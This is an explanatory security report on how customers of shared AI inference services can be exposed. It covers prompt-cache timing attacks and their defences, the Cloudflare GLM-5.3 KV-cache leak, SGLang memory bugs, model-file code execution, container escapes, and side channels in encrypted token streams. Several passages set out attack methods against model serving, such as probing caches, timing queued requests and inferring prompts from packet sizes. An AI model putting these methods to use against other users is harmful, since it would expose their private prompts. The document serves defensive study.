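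| Service | Who can share a cache | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organisation, within one region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours |
| OpenAI models on Azure, in memory | One Azure subscription | Usually 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most an hour |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | 5 minutes or one hour |
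| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation | Set by Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud | One project, according to Google | 5 minutes or one hour |

Anthropic says that prompt caches on Google Cloud are separated by organisation rather than by project. Either boundary would keep out other customers, but a company that uses separate projects to keep two departments apart should test whether those projects share a cache.

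An organisation-wide cache can also let people inside the organisation test what others have sent. For example, an employee with API access could check whether a colleague had sent a known draft of a redundancy plan. The risk is greater when an application serves the public through one account, because its end users share the organisation's cache and may not know or trust one another.

For older models that offer a choice, OpenAI normally keeps cache entries for up to 24 hours. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) get the shorter in-memory setting by default, which usually clears an entry after 5 to 10 minutes without use. A shorter lifetime gives an attacker less time to test guesses, though it doesn't stop a single well-chosen guess.

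### What makes an attack difficult

Services look for cache matches only at certain checkpoints, which makes it much harder for an attacker to read text word by word. On many older models, OpenAI counts matches in steps of 128 tokens. On newer models, it looks for them mainly at the ends of messages or at points the customer has marked. Anthropic stores cache entries only at marked points. An attacker must therefore guess everything up to the next checkpoint correctly before seeing a hit. If each of 128 tokens had only two plausible values, there would be 2¹²⁸ combinations, a number with 39 digits. If the attacker could check one token at a time, it would take at most 256 guesses.

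Checkpoints protect text less well when it has a fixed form. If a clinic's prompt is a public template with one patient name and one diagnosis, an attacker can guess both together. Yan and Zhang tested this attack with 500 possible names and 500 conditions. It recovered the correct pair in 59.4% of cases on the 14-billion-parameter model but never on the smallest one.

Minimum prompt lengths for caching protect users less than they might seem to, because the private part of a prompt often follows a long public part. OpenAI caches a prompt on its recent models only if it has at least 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic's minimum ranges from 512 to 4,096, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public prompt openings used by the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens. Only two contained details that change between runs, such as a date or folder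 name, and in both, these details came after more than 98% of the text. An attacker could therefore reproduce enough of the opening to reach the minimum.

Rate limits matter mainly when an attacker is trying to recover a long secret. At Song and colleagues' rate, recovering 200 tokens would take about 12 requests per second to finish within 30 minutes, or about 74 per second to finish within five. Confirming one known document can take as little as one request.

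Noise makes a single measurement unreliable. Gu and colleagues scored how well one response time separated hits from misses, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For providers with global caches, the scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 when measured from the customer's side. Repeating the measurement helps an auditor, who can create a new random prompt each time, more than an attacker, whose first attempt may put the guess into the cache. Song and colleagues worked around this by sending unrelated prompts to push old entries out, but this could also remove the victim's entries.

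Sun and Xiao found a way to detect cache hits despite much of the timing noise. Engines process waiting requests in steps, each with a limited number of tokens, and usually in order of arrival. If one request skips 1,024 tokens because they are cached, every request behind it moves forward by that amount. In their test, all 16 requests behind a cache hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore time several of its own harmless requests queued behind the guess, instead of timing the response to the guess itself.

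They measured the result as an advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Random guessing gives 0 and a perfect method gives 1. They replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure on a single vLLM server at up to half its capacity. For a 1,024-token text, timing the response to the guess itself gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19. Timing the requests behind it gave at least 0.98, even for texts of 256 tokens. One reading took 20 to 176 requests, which a few ordinary accounts could send.

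The attack was less effective on busier and larger systems. At three-quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, because the server had sometimes already discarded the victim's text. With four servers and a router that sent repeated text back to the same machine, the advantage was 0.60 to 0.71 for 1,024-token texts. When the router ignored the cache and the attacker sent one guess, it was at most 0.11. Sun and Xiao tested no commercial service, so these figures don't show how well the method would work against one.

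Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if very few of the attacker's guesses are cached. In Sun and Xiao's replay, fewer than 0.61% of texts outside the cache looked cached. If one in 100 of the attacker's guesses is cached, a positive result is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is, that minimum drops to 14%. The method is therefore most useful to someone with a good reason to suspect that a particular text is cached, such as the competitor with the leaked instructions.

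### How the defences compare

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. An engine can do this by adding a customer-specific value, called a salt, to the label of each prompt's first block. Identical texts from different customers then no longer match. This removes the timing leak between customers, but the engine has to process common text again for each one.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing* reports that separate caches raised time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The slowdown depends on how much text customers have in common. In three collections of prompts, the share of cached text that one user could reuse from others ranged from 9% to 63%.

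Several research systems try to recover some of that speed:

- SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, keeps new text private until filters have judged it harmless. Simple rules look for items such as email addresses, a small model checks less obvious cases, and a large model handles the doubtful ones.
- CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues proposed in March 2026, lets a second customer reuse a block once. It then flags the block and cuts short later reuse by others.
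- Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first receives a normal response. After a rapid second one, Mirage delays the whole response so that a hit looks like a miss.

| Defence | What can still leak | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing between customers, but users inside one boundary still share | TTFT up 2.3% to 38.9% in SafeKV's tests |
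| SafeKV | Text the filters judge harmless, including by mistake | Up to 40.58% less added delay than separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | The first reuse, and the flags themselves | Loses later reuse of flagged blocks |
| Mirage | The first guess, and possibly the effect on other requests | About 150 ms normally, 418 ms when it suspects an attack |
| Random delays on every response | An advantage of 0.1, even with the delays in the next column | Average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds |

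It can be hard to decide which text is sensitive, as SafeKV requires. The fact that a customer's system has just retrieved a public medical article may reveal what the customer asked, even though the article contains no secrets. In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, an attacker who knew when a victim asked a question picked the retrieved passage from four candidates 85% to 97% of the time.

CacheSolidarity's flags created a new leak. A flag left by the victim's request changes how much of a later prompt is served from the cache, and Sun and Xiao detected this change with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. They could also detect the first reuse, with an advantage of about 0.98. Before running these tests, they fixed a fault that left old flags in place, and they kept the system's protection always on, the setting least favourable to an attacker.

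In Yan and Zhang's own tests of Mirage, each of the three attacks they tried succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases, and throughput under heavy load was about 1.6 times what it was with separate caches. But Mirage keeps a separate count for each signed-in user, so an attacker with ten accounts may get ten undelayed guesses. Ten guesses would rarely reveal an unknown password, but one is enough to check for a known document.

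A more serious doubt is that Mirage may not hide the time a hit saves. It delays the suspicious response, but the graphics processor moves straight on to other work, so requests queued behind the guess may still finish early. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but they analysed an idealised version of the same approach, in which the response to a hit looks exactly like the response to a miss. Requests queued behind the guess still gave the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Yan and Zhang checked the timing and order of the attacker's guesses but not the effect on unrelated requests in the queue.

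Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on how much time customers can save by sharing a cache. Suppose no attacker can achieve an advantage above ε, and k other accounts have sent a certain text. If a customer's waiting time can vary by at most R seconds, sharing that text can shorten the customer's average wait by at most R × k × ε seconds. With R = 1, k = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 10 milliseconds. The limit exists because a customer whose answer comes faster when somebody else has sent the text can notice the difference. If nothing leaks, customers gain no speed from each other's text, although the provider could still save energy.

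Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other. Providers can still allow some reuse between these groups if they are willing to reveal that somebody uses a common public tool. Sun and colleagues modelled a cache that shares the public opening of a prompt between customers and keeps the rest separate for each customer. In a replay of 5,713 requests, this raised costs by only 1.7% to 2.5%.

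### What customers can do

A company that buys access directly can put departments with different secrets into separate workspaces or organisations. A company that uses a router can supply its own provider key, which restored separation in all three of Fahey's tests, although the router can still read the prompts.

A developer whose application serves many users through one account has to separate them. OpenAI's API accepts a cache key for each user, and its documentation recommends separate keys to prevent one user from probing for another's cached text. In 2025 Fahey considered the key only a hint about which machine should handle a request. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI describes the key as keeping each user's "cache accounting" separate. That wording clearly covers the reported token counts but may not cover timing, so a developer with sensitive users should check both with the Alice-and-Bob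 test.

If a service has no such key, a developer can place a long, secret random string, different for each user, before any private text. The cache matches prompts from the beginning, so another user's prompt would stop matching at that string. The public instructions and tool definitions can stay in front of the string, so the application keeps most of the savings.

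## Faults in shared serving software

Cache timing reveals only whether someone has sent a certain text, but a bug in the serving software can put one customer's text into another customer's answer, even if nobody is attacking the service. If the software mixes up which memory belongs to which request, the model may process another customer's data as part of the current prompt.

### The Cloudflare Workers AI incident

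Cloudflare disclosed a fault of this kind on 26 October 2026, in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model*. Workers AI is Cloudflare's hosting service, and GLM-5.3 is an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Between 27 August and 9 September, 155 answers from the model contained data from other customers' recent requests. The prompts for all 155 were longer than 681,280 tokens.

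KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) traces the leak to two mistakes. Cloudflare offered a context window (the maximum length of prompt and answer together) of 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on its prefill servers held only 681,280. SGLang, the inference engine, then mishandled prompts that did not fit:

1. SGLang marked the long prompt as rejected and replaced it with a placeholder of one token.
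2. A later check looked at whether the request had finished, but not at whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued.
3. The prefill server processed the placeholder and wrote one page, a small fixed-size block of the KV cache.
4. The decode server read all the pages it had reserved for the original prompt. Apart from the first, they still held keys and values from earlier requests, because engines usually save time by overwriting old pages instead of erasing them.
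5. The customer received a fluent answer and the status code 200, which means success.

If a page held 64 tokens, for example, a prompt of 700,000 tokens would need 10,938 pages. Prefill would write one, and the other 10,937 would hold whatever data was there before. The model uses the numbers in these old pages as it would use the keys and values of any prompt, so it can quote or summarise the text they came from. An insurer that submitted a large archive of claims might get back a summary of a stranger's contract.

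The figure of 155 is the number of answers, which may differ from the number of customers affected, because one answer could draw on several customers' requests and the same request could leak into several answers. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) notes that Cloudflare did not say in its post whether it had contacted the affected customers.

### Why testing missed it

Cloudflare knew before the launch that the cache was smaller than the context window, but expected SGLang to return an error for prompts that did not fit. Digital Matters reports that Cloudflare's tests checked status codes and streaming output, while KIberblick reports that they checked status codes and speed. By either account, the tests did not check whether the answers were correct.

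The fault could have made the service look faster. Cloudflare had measured prefill at about 10,160 tokens per second on the previous model, GLM-5.2. At that speed, 700,000 tokens take more than a minute, while a one-token placeholder takes almost no time. A test for slow responses alone would have missed the fault. A better test would have been to put an invented phrase near the start of a very long prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

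The long context window was new. In June, Cloudflare announced in *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) that the earlier model would start with a window of 262,144 tokens, although it could support 1,048,576. Prompts within the smaller window would have fitted easily into a cache of 681,280 tokens.

An SGLang user had reported the symptom on 6 July, 52 days before GLM-5.3 launched on Workers AI. The report described garbage output and did not mention a data leak, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Leftover pages contain other customers' data on a busy public service, but on a test server they may contain fragments of the tester's own prompts, which look like nonsense when the model combines them.

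Customers also have difficulty recognizing a leak, because language models invent names and facts, so one strange answer is weak evidence. Leftover data becomes a more likely explanation if the same long prompt repeatedly produces coherent text about unrelated subjects, with different subjects each time. The customer should save the answers and report them as a possible security incident, since a support team may treat a complaint about quality as routine.

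Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day and reproduced the leak within 25 minutes of doing so. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) reproduces the public notice from that day, which mentioned only increased errors with GLM-5.3. Cloudflare published the full explanation almost seven weeks later, on the same day that the SGLang team published its own account.

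Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the fault, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts. Someone who knew about the fault could have collected other customers' data by sending very long prompts, but would have had little control over whose data they received.

Cloudflare has since enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the context window, and it compares the two sizes before each deployment. SGLang now rejects overlong prompts before any data moves between servers.

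### Late writes and the SGLang fixes

The SGLang team also described faults in which data arrives after its memory has been reassigned. Suppose customer A cancels a request while the prefill server is still copying A's keys and values to the decode server. The decode server frees A's pages and assigns them to customer B. The rest of A's data then arrives and overwrites part of B's. B's answer may contain nonsense or something from A's prompt.

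The SGLang team calls this a "distributed use-after-free". In an ordinary use-after-free bug, a program keeps using memory it has already released. Here the release and the use happen on different machines, so one server may release memory while another is still writing to it. Default configurations had been vulnerable since the 0.4 series of early 2025.

Only installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers are affected, and only if they transfer the cache with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI, three data-transfer systems. KIberblick lists the fixes:

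- Version 0.5.21 protects installations that use Mooncake or NIXL by default.
- Version 0.5.22, released on 19 October, extends this to MORI. Cloudflare recommends this version or a newer one.
- Some individual corrections arrive only in version 0.5.23, and older release series will not receive the fixes.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had a similar problem in its own service. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's engineering post, reports that users of GLM-5 coding agents saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters. Engineers could not reproduce these errors under normal test conditions, but when they simulated heavy load, the errors appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests. The main cause was that the decode server reused cache memory before the prefill server had finished writing to it.

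Zhipu changed the decode server so that it reclaims memory only after the prefill server confirms that its writes have finished or never started. The share of faulty requests fell from more than 0.001% to less than 0.0003%, or from over 1,000 to under 300 per 100 million calls. The service handles hundreds of millions of calls a day. The summary shows how such faults occur in practice, but it mentions corrupted answers and no leaked prompts, so it is not evidence that customers' data escaped.

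### Checks that catch different mistakes

Cloudflare described a safeguard for its shared KV cache 24 days before the GLM-5.3 launch. Each page gets a tag that changes whenever the engine reassigns the page, and the server records which pages and tags each request should use. If a tag does not match, the server stops the request. The safeguard changed speed by less than 1% in Cloudflare's tests. However, operators have to switch it on for each deployment.

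These tags would probably not have caught the GLM-5.3 fault. The decode server was reading pages it had correctly reserved for the request, so the tags should have matched, but the new data had not been written to those pages. Late writes can evade the tags for a similar reason, since customer B owns the page that customer A's data overwrites.

SGLang offers a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the cache. The decode server recalculates it after the transfer and compares the two values. This can reveal missing or altered data even when the page belongs to the right request, but it doesn't detect changes made after the comparison. The checksum is off by default because it slows the engine, and it doesn't yet cover every model architecture.

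Zhipu monitors answers for signs of corruption. Its system uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Damaged cache data can cause the model to reject unusually many proposals. Zhipu stops an answer longer than 128 tokens if the average number of tokens accepted at a time falls below 1.4. It also stops an answer if the model accepts more than 96% of the proposals, which can indicate endless repetition. These checks may miss a leak like Cloudflare's, because a fluent answer about the wrong customer's text can look statistically normal.

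Erasing pages before reuse would protect privacy more directly. In the Cloudflare case, the customer would still have received a wrong answer, but the pages would have held no data from other customers. Erasing them takes time on every request and would not stop a late write from another customer.

The GLM-5.3 incident also shows why software should stop when it can't do what an operator has asked. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026) explains that SGLang used to change or ignore some settings it could not support, then continue with a warning. The new release instead refuses to start or rejects the request in the cases it covers. SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, so one fault can affect many hosts at once.

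### The Redis bug of March 2023

An earlier leak at OpenAI also began with cancelled requests. On 20 March 2023, the company took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The fault was in an open-source library that connected ChatGPT's servers to Redis, a fast database that kept user information in memory.

According to OpenAI's account of the outage, the software sent requests to Redis through a shared connection and expected the replies in order. If the software cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the queue, and the next request on that connection could receive the previous user's data. A change to OpenAI's servers that morning had caused many more cancellations than usual.

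The bug may also have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. This included names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it.

The Redis bug affected the website's database, whereas Cloudflare's fault affected the model's working memory, the KV cache. Database records normally include an account number, so a program can check the owner before displaying them. Keys and values in a KV cache have no such label unless the engine keeps one separately. Once the model has turned them into an answer, a program cannot easily tell which words came from another customer.

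### Can requests in the same batch affect one another?

Batching is normally safe because the model does not use one request's tokens when processing another's. Some mixture-of-experts models could weaken this separation. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

The danger arises when each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from the whole batch. Suppose an expert has two places and your token scores 0.6. If two strangers' tokens score 0.9 and 0.5, your token gets the second place. If the 0.5 were 0.7, your token would lose its place and your answer could change, even with the same prompt. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) that an attacker could use this effect to alter other users' answers in a small experimental model.

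In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues went further and recovered a victim's prompt by testing guesses in the same batch. A correct guess received the same score as the victim's token, and the software's rule for breaking ties then affected which one the expert accepted. The attacker could detect the result in their own output. The attack needed about 100 queries per token on average, so a 200-token prompt would take about 20,000 queries, each with the victim's prompt in the batch.

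The researchers used a two-layer version of the open model Mixtral, modified so that each expert chose tokens from the batch instead of each token choosing its experts, as in the released model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model also states that the model does not drop tokens when it generates answers. Without a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, one user's tokens cannot displace another's.

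The attack would also be difficult to run on a busy service, because continuous batching changes the group of requests between steps and customers normally can't choose which machine handles their prompts. There is little reason to expect it to work against current services that use the usual routing methods. But companies with closed models rarely publish these details, so their customers can't rule the attack out. A provider could also reintroduce the problem by limiting experts' capacity to save money, without changing the model's name.

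### Models that run code

The faults above occur inside the inference engine. Some hosting platforms also let customers upload their own models, which adds another risk because loading a model can run code. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as data. A server that loads a malicious pickle file may carry out its instructions. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the model's numbers without executable instructions, but an uploaded model may still come with separate code.

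In 2026, SGLang still had a flaw of this kind. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned in a note that loading weights from a Hugging Face repository could run an attacker's code on the server. In the same note, it described a leak of API keys and a way to steal model weights from servers with no API keys configured.

SGLang also used pickle for messages between its own components. An attacker who could reach those components over the network could send a malicious message instead of uploading a model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) describes one case in which the attacker did not have to log in. Cullen reports in the CERT/CC note that the developers had begun replacing pickle with a safer format but left pickle on by default. Operators could turn it off and restrict network access to the affected components.

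Flaws in shared serving software can expose more than one server. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang in November 2026 to run code on an inference server, then reached other systems.

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz tested what an uploaded program could reach on three AI platforms. It privately reported the flaws it found, and the companies fixed or mitigated them before publication.

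| Platform | How Wiz ran its code | What failed to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It uploaded a model in pickle format | The program could obtain the host machine's cloud identity and use its permissions |
| Replicate | It uploaded a model packaged with its own software | The program could reach a Redis queue that handled several customers' requests |
| SAP AI Core | It submitted an ordinary training job | The program could bypass network restrictions and reach internal services, including ones that held customers' cloud credentials |

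An attacker could have used Replicate's shared queue to read other customers' prompts and change their results. On SAP AI Core, Wiz gained administrator rights over the cluster of machines that ran customers' jobs. These were controlled tests and do not show that criminals used the same routes.

The results matter most for platforms that run code from strangers. Customers have fewer ways to attack one another on a service that offers only the provider's own models, because they can send text but cannot choose which program loads it. Even there, a flaw in the engine may let an attacker run code by sending a specially formed request.

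### Containers and cloud permissions

Platforms usually run an uploaded model inside a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. The host limits what the program can access, but containers on one machine normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes a container inside one must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

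Containers need special software, such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, to use a graphics processor. Parts of the toolkit run with high privileges on the host. In September 2024 Wiz disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, so it released another update in February 2025 to close a bypass.

Wiz disclosed another escape, CVE-2025-23266, in July 2025. The toolkit ran a privileged setup program that accepted some settings from the container. An attacker could use those settings to make the program load malicious code before the container's restrictions took effect. The attack needed only a three-line container file, and the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it.

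Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments contained vulnerable software. Outsiders could attack a smaller share, since many organisations run only containers they trust. The danger was greatest on managed AI services that ran customers' containers on shared machines. Such a service can limit the damage from a future flaw by giving each customer a separate virtual machine, though this is less efficient.

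A program may not need to escape its container to cause harm if its cloud identity has too many permissions. Cloud services give programs these identities so that they can open files or start other jobs. An uploaded model whose identity can read every file in an account can do so from inside its container.

Researchers have found this problem on the large clouds' AI platforms:

- In November 2024 Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported that a malicious model deployed on Google's Vertex AI could steal other models in the same project. Google fixed the flaws.
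- In 2025 Orca Security showed that someone who could edit files in an Azure Machine Learning storage account could change scripts that later ran with wider permissions. Microsoft considered storage access equivalent to control of the computing jobs, but changed how the service loaded the scripts.
- In January 2026 XM Cyber reported that users with limited permissions on Vertex AI could take over more powerful identities that Google manages. Google said that the service was working as intended.

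These cases involved boundaries inside one organisation's account or project, so they do not show that one Google or Microsoft customer could read another's data. They still matter to a company that lets a contractor deploy a model or keeps two departments' work in one project. Separate projects and narrow permissions limit what a malicious model can reach, even if the provider's default permissions are too broad.

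### When one tenant uses up the capacity

A customer can also harm others without seeing or changing their data. Shared machines have limited memory and processing time, and a few very long requests can use much of both.

According to Cloudflare's published figures for GLM-5.2 with compressed weights, one group of eight graphics processors had room for about 1.18 million tokens of KV cache, enough for 144 requests of 8,192 tokens each. A single request that used the full context window of 1,048,576 tokens would take 89% of that space and leave room for only 16 of the smaller requests. Any others would have to wait or go to other machines.

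The long request would also take about 103 seconds to process at Cloudflare's measured prefill speed. Engines can divide prefill into pieces and let shorter requests run between them, but this doesn't reduce the total work. If the engine discards stored prompts to make room, other customers may lose their cache hits and the discounts that come with them.

Long answers tie up the machines in a different way, by occupying places in the batch of requests being processed together. With 64 requests running at once, Cloudflare's GLM-5.2 configuration produced 1,933 tokens per second in total, or about 30 per request. At that rate, an answer of 100,000 tokens would occupy its place for about 55 minutes. In Cloudflare's tests of Kimi K2.6 with a 16-bit cache, memory ran out at 32 requests, so a 33rd would have had to wait for one to finish.

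This can happen by accident, for instance when a company submits a backlog of long documents or a faulty program keeps retrying. An attacker can also cause it deliberately. Customers see only delays and errors, so they usually can't tell an attack from a surge in demand.

A limit on requests alone is poor protection. If every customer may send 60 requests per minute, one who sends 1,000 tokens each time uses 60,000 input tokens per minute, while one who fills the context window each time uses almost 63 million. Providers therefore need to limit tokens as well as requests, and to cap how much cache memory each customer can occupy. They also need to consider linked accounts, since an attacker can split traffic among several.

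Rate limits may have to come from software outside the engine. SGLang's new router, released with version 1.0, does not yet support rate limiting, so an operator who switches to it needs another program to enforce the limits. Customers who cannot tolerate delays can pay for reserved capacity where a provider offers it, but some of the processors they pay for sit idle when demand is low.

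## What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

A network observer, such as the owner of a public Wi-Fi router, only records other people's encrypted packets, which requires no account with the provider and no flaw in its software. The observer sends nothing, unlike a tenant who probes a shared cache by timing their own requests.

Web traffic normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which makes text unreadable but barely changes its length:

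encrypted size = original size + a constant

TLS also doesn't hide when each packet was sent. Most services stream answers, so 300 tokens may travel as 300 encrypted messages, each with its own size and arrival time. If a provider sent every answer in one piece, an observer would learn little more than its approximate length and how long it took to generate. The prompt usually travels all at once and reveals mainly its length, so most attacks use the answer's traffic to infer the question.

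### Three signals in a streamed answer

- Token length. Each message contains a token and some formatting of nearly constant size, so an observer can subtract the formatting and find the number of characters in the token. "Your claim was denied." might give the lengths 4, 6, 4, 7 and 1, counting the space before each word. "Your claim was closed." gives the same lengths, so they narrow down the text without settling it.
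- Rhythm of generation. The gaps between tokens depend on the model, the hardware and sometimes the text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as harder ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time for both.
- Bursts from speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model keeps those before its first disagreement, then adds one of its own. If it accepts four tokens out of five, the customer receives five almost together. If it rejects the first, the customer receives one. Predictable text therefore tends to arrive in larger bursts.

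A burst of tokens appears as one large packet or several packets close together, depending on the server. Hiding each token's length doesn't hide how many tokens arrived at once.

### Recovering the text

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) treated the sequence of token lengths as a language to translate. They trained one model to guess the first sentence of an answer and another to guess each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. The training data came from about 550,000 GPT-4 answers.

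In a test on 10,000 other answers, the attack captured the topic of 53% of first sentences and came very close to the meaning of 27%. For whole answers, the figures were 38% and 9%. First sentences are easier to recover because assistants often begin with stock phrases. The paper's abstract presents the first-sentence figures as percentages of responses, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) does the same, which overstates how much of a conversation the attack recovered.

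The test for capturing a topic was also loose. A reconstruction passed if its similarity to the original exceeded 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers chose this threshold after asking 100 people which reconstructions captured the original content. But a sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function passed even though the attack replaced liver function with "sleep patterns", and the organ may be what the user wanted to keep private. The success rate for first sentences fell from 53% to 28% on topics unlike the training data. The rate was 17.7% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

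A later attack combined token lengths with burst sizes and tried to recover the user's prompt as well. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, assumed that the attacker could use the same application as the victim and record its traffic. The attack works in four steps:

1. Classify the topic of the victim's conversation from its traffic.
2. Find recorded conversations on that topic with similar traffic.
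3. Have a language model write an answer that fits the observed lengths, and guess the prompt behind it.
4. Send the guessed prompt to the application, compare the new traffic with the victim's, and improve the guess.

The attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on medical and legal applications, as measured by scores that combined characters, phrases and meaning. The researchers built their prompts from structured datasets. The medical prompts, for example, asked which disease on a list best matched a set of symptoms. Part of the score may therefore reflect the repeated format, and the attack would probably do worse on free-form conversation.

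An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can recover exact details without seeing the answer. Carlini and Nasr put a secret number in a prompt and added a question about its first digit. The small drafting model always answered "no", while the large model usually answered correctly. When the correct answer was "yes", the draft was therefore usually rejected, which caused a visible delay. The best wording produced the expected timing difference 97.2% of the time. The attack worked on open models that the researchers ran themselves, and it requires much more access than watching a network.

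### Identifying the topic

Choosing between a few topics takes much less information than reconstructing a sentence. Using timing alone, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical from programming conversations on open models with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after several exchanges. On ChatGPT's website, they also used packet sizes and were 79% accurate for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o from a single answer, where guessing would be right half the time.

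These timing patterns can go out of date. After about a month, an attack trained on GPT-3.5 was no better than guessing, though the attack on Claude still worked. The GPT-3.5 attack probably failed because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether speculative bursts could reveal which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked. They trained a classifier on up to 30 recordings of each question, then gave it new ones. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

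| Speculative method | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE, on a remote vLLM server | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Answers vary more at higher temperatures, which usually makes the pattern harder to recognise. REST, which takes its drafts from a store of earlier conversations, produced the most stable bursts. Rewording the questions lowered the best accuracy to between about 19% and 40% for the three methods tested this way. The attack is therefore much better at recognising a known question than at working out an unfamiliar one.

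On the remote server, more than 1,500 miles from the customer, packet sizes gave 77.6% accuracy and timing only 14.4%. Simulated heavy load reduced the timing result to 6.4% and left the size result unchanged. Network delays alter the gaps between packets but not the amount of data the server sends.

In *Whisper Leak*, the broadest test of commercial models, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used a classifier to try to detect questions about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each of 28 hosted models 100 versions of the question, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data to test whether the classifier recognised new wording.

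They scored each classifier by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Their summary score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 100% for a perfect classifier. It exceeded 97% for 17 of the 28 models and was lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%.

Sending several tokens at a time did not always prevent detection. Alibaba's two Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored at least 99% on both. However, the researchers compared questions about money laundering with random questions on varied subjects, such as rainbows and job screening. The results don't show whether the attack could distinguish money laundering from a similar subject, such as tax evasion.

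### When the topic is one conversation in 10,000

As with tests for cached prompts, most alarms can be false if the topic is rare. Suppose an internet provider monitors a million conversations, of which 100 concern money laundering. Its classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It finds 95 of the 100 conversations, but it also flags 9,999 innocent ones. Its precision is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

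The classifier labels 99% of all conversations correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could flag only about one in 10,500 non-target conversations.

Microsoft's results for GPT-4o on its Azure service show the same effect. The classifier's summary score was 90.1%, but McDonald and Bar Or projected that only 1.1% of the conversations it flagged would concern the topic if one conversation in about 10,000 did. This projection used a threshold so strict that the classifier found just 5% of the relevant conversations.

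For 17 other models, the paper projects 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning that the classifiers find 20% of the relevant conversations. The classifiers raised no false alarms in the test at that threshold, but the test was small. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected. In a set of that size, a single false alarm would reduce the projected precision at 50% recall from 100% to 10.5%, which is the figure the paper gives for four models. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.13%, which would mean a precision of about 1.5% at 20% recall. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, also warns that the amount and variety of the test data limit these projections.

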